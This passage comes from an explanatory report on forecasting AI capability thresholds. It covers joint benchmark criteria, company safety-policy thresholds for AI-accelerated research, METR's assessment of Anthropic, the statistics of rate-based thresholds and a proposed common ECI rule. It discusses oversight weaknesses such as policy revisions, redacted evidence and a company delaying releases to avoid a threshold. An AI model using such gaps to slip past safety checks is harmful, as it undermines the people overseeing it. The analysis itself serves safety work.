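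Requiring actual use adds another step after capability. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Differences in how people interpret the two questions may also contribute to the 69-year gap.

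### When criteria fall together

Multiplying probabilities can also make a joint threshold look too distant. If a system fails many criteria because it lacks one ability, a single advance can let it meet them all. ChatGPT met five of the milestones in the 2022 researcher survey at once, which a forecaster who had multiplied five small probabilities would have considered almost impossible. A system that could learn from months of experience might likewise improve at hundreds of occupations together. On this view, the date depends mainly on when that ability arrives, and the number of occupations matters little.

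Companies may also move faster on the last criterion than its past trend suggests. When ten abilities are missing, companies divide their attention among them. Once nine are in place, the tenth becomes more valuable because it completes the set. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in its first months, which shows that progress on a slow criterion can speed up.

A criterion that appears to lag may only be untested. This may be true of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it seems to have been true of Angry Birds in the 2016 survey. Forecasters can account for this by adding a criterion that someone runs the test in time. If there is a 70% chance that a system will be able to meet a target by the deadline, and a 60% chance that someone will then demonstrate it in time, the question has a 42% chance of resolving "yes".

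Published scores can also hide progress on a joint target. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from Epoch AI's set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing finished tasks lowers the average score, so the average can stay flat while AI takes over one task after another. Removing them doesn't change the date on which AI can do every task, because that date depends on the last task.

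## Can the capability thresholds in company safety policies be forecast?

They can, but much less precisely than benchmark scores, because the forecaster has to predict how a company will interpret its own evidence as well as how fast its models will improve. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company declared met on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, after 11 weeks examining the company's data, METR had published an estimate that ranged from well below the threshold to well above it.

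### Abilities, harms and private evidence

Most company thresholds describe something a model could do or the damage it could cause, rather than a score on a public test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes company thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 describes a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes a model whose use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A forecaster can at least try to estimate when a model will meet OpenAI's threshold, but "substantially" in DeepMind's could mean 1.5 times the historical rate or five times.

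The company usually decides whether a model has crossed its threshold, often with evidence that outsiders can't see. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence for this conclusion, including internal research tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

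Companies also rewrite their policies while forecasts are open, as OpenAI did when it dropped its persuasion category. Anthropic lists four new versions of its policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. In the April version, the AI research threshold compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. The July version adds a comparison with the fastest sustained rate the company has actually seen without such help. It also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration, while the April version required only that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to meet, so a forecast made in the spring was for an easier threshold.

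The consequences of crossing a threshold can change too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced this requirement with more flexible responses in February 2026. A company may find it easier to announce that it has crossed a threshold when doing so doesn't oblige it to stop training.

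### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both what it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
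- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The word "expects" matters a great deal, because it means that a forecast by Anthropic's own staff can meet the first condition.

Progress at twice the rate means two years of earlier progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At twice the rate, a year's progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of earlier algorithmic progress in one year.

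Researchers must therefore be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then speeds up only with the square root of labour, so making it three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that labour has increased by a factor of four to nine, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. She raises this to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

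Under the same assumptions, a productivity survey could mislead a forecaster. Doubling research labour makes algorithmic progress 1.41 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, where algorithms provide half of all progress, overall progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast. A forecaster who expected the threshold to be crossed when engineers became twice as productive would be far too early.

### METR's assessment

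The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

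METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace before then. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period for its overall judgement.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
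| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

According to METR, the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the older scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic is an error in the baseline.

On the second condition, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier level. That easily counts as "substantial", and the policy does not require AI to account for all of the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

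Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, so readers have the estimate of "about 2" but not most of the reasons for it.

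The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

### "May imminently meet" or already crossed?

Anthropic's published position changed quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the changes through the documents for the company's planned share sale and its other reports.

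| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates a factor of about 2 |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
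| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts. She compared its two main findings, that the pace had doubled and that this was mostly due to AI, with the policy's two conditions, and found that both conditions seemed to be met.

In the first week of November, she and Anthropic disagreed about whether an estimate so close to the threshold counts as crossing it. They did not obviously disagree about the size of the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August report, put the factor just below 2 and considered a higher true value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The definition does not specify how confident Anthropic must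 be that the threshold has been crossed. A factor of about 2 is enough if the best estimate decides, but not if Anthropic must be fairly sure, because the range starts at 1.3.

The baseline may be a second source of disagreement. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had mainly come from factors other than AI. If that faster pace lasted for three model generations, it could count as the fastest sustained rate without AI, and progress would have to reach twice that pace to cross the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index rose 15 points a year at first, 20 points a year after a speed-up mostly unrelated to AI, and 30 points a year now. The current pace is twice the first figure but only 1.5 times the second. METR's baseline averages over the whole period to October 2025, so it could be lower than the one the policy calls for.

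Cotra had based this conclusion on progress METR had already measured. In the statement of 10 November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion based on the acceleration it expects from future models. Zinner points out that the company has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

A forecast about this threshold could therefore resolve in several ways, depending on whether it asked about Anthropic's declaration, its findings about released models or the actual pace of progress. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, but as of the day before, it had not found that any released model met it. Nobody can say when the pace of progress actually doubled. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, as it writes in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).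 According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

### Why a rate is harder to date than a level

A single model can cross a threshold on a capability level by scoring high enough. To tell whether a threshold on the rate of progress has been crossed, evaluators need several models to estimate the current rate and an earlier rate to compare it with.

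Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals over a year, and each index value has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(ti − t̄)² = 2/√0.625 = 2.5 points a year

where ti is each release date in years and t̄ is their average. If the true pace is 28 points a year and the baseline is known to be exactly 14, the 95% interval for the pace runs from 23 to 33 points, which is 1.65 to 2.35 times the baseline. A year of data can't show whether the pace has doubled. For a threshold on the level of the index, the same 2-point error would move the crossing date by less than four weeks.

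The choice of baseline can matter more than the noise. On Epoch AI's public index, a pace of 28 points a year is twice that of reasoning models but 4.7 times that of other models. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate as the baseline, but it defines "sustained" in model generations instead of months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview within four and a half months, so if each counts as a generation, a short burst of progress could set the baseline.

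Forecasts also depend on which models the forecaster can see. Mowshowitz notes that estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 in roughly six weeks. The last increase came from adding unreleased models. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

The table shows when METR's range would first exclude 2, which gives an idea of how long the question could stay open. The range runs from 1.3 to 3, so both ends are about a factor of 1.5 away from 2. If models keep coming out at a steady rate, doubling the length of the record doubles the number of models and spreads them over twice the time, which reduces the error in the slope by a factor of about 2^1.5, or 2.8. For the table, METR's range is treated as a 95% interval based on one year of data from October 2025, and is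 assumed to narrow at this rate around the true multiple.

| True multiple | Interval first excludes 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | January 2027 |
| 1.8 | April 2028 |
| 2.0 | Never |
| 2.2 | June 2028 |
| 2.5 | April 2027 |

If the pace is within about 10% of the threshold, the question will stay undecided until 2028. Even these dates are optimistic, because the calculation treats all of the uncertainty as noise that more models will average out. More data from 2027 won't show how fast Anthropic was improving in 2024 or settle which benchmarks belong in the index. If AI keeps accelerating research, the multiple will move further above 2 and the data could settle the question sooner, but Anthropic would have met the threshold some time before that.

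### A common rule based on the ECI

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes a rule that outsiders could apply to every company. Its threshold is AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure progress with the ECI.
2. Fit a baseline trend, r0, to the company's models from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward with time, steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never count as a break.
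3. Compare the company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before it. The company has crossed the threshold if (C2 − C1)/(t2 − t1) ≥ 5 · r0, where C is a model's index value and t its release date.

The proposal uses the ECI rather than METR's time horizons because METR's test had become too easy by May 2026, while the ECI covers a longer history and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to it. The rule needs only the speed of improvement, so the index can be useful even if it misses some important abilities.

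The factor of five comes from OpenAI's wording, with "several months" read as three. The proposal shows that this matches Anthropic's doubling in one respect. The extra progress, measured in time at the old pace, is

extra progress = (multiple − 1) × duration

Five times the pace for three months and twice the pace for a year both give 12 extra months (4 × 3 and 1 × 12).

The proposal tests the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos had an index value of 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had 145, which is a pace of 43.6 points a year. This is 2.66 times the baseline pace of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Mythos did not cross the threshold. By the formula above, it represented about seven extra months of progress.

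A rule like this is easier to forecast because it converts a rate of progress back into a score that a model must reach. With a baseline of 14 points a year, a model would have to score 17.5 points higher than one released three months earlier. The public scores of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 11.5 points apart over five months, while the rule would have required a gap of 29 points. The two scores may come from different versions of the index.

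The rule's designers acknowledge several weaknesses. The rule does not check whether AI caused the acceleration, although they argue that faster progress is a concern whatever the cause. It measures past progress, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. A company could avoid a crossing by delaying a release, since the public often doesn't know when a model became available internally. Changes in the benchmarks or test conditions can also alter the slope.

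Another problem is that the equivalence to Anthropic's threshold holds for the total amount of extra progress, but the rule depends only on the pace. A company that worked at twice its old pace for five years would gain five extra years of progress without ever reaching a multiple of five. If METR's estimate is right and the pace stays at about 2, Anthropic will never cross the proposed threshold, although it has already declared its own threshold met. The two wordings would be equivalent under a rule that triggered at 12 months of extra progress, however long that took to build up.
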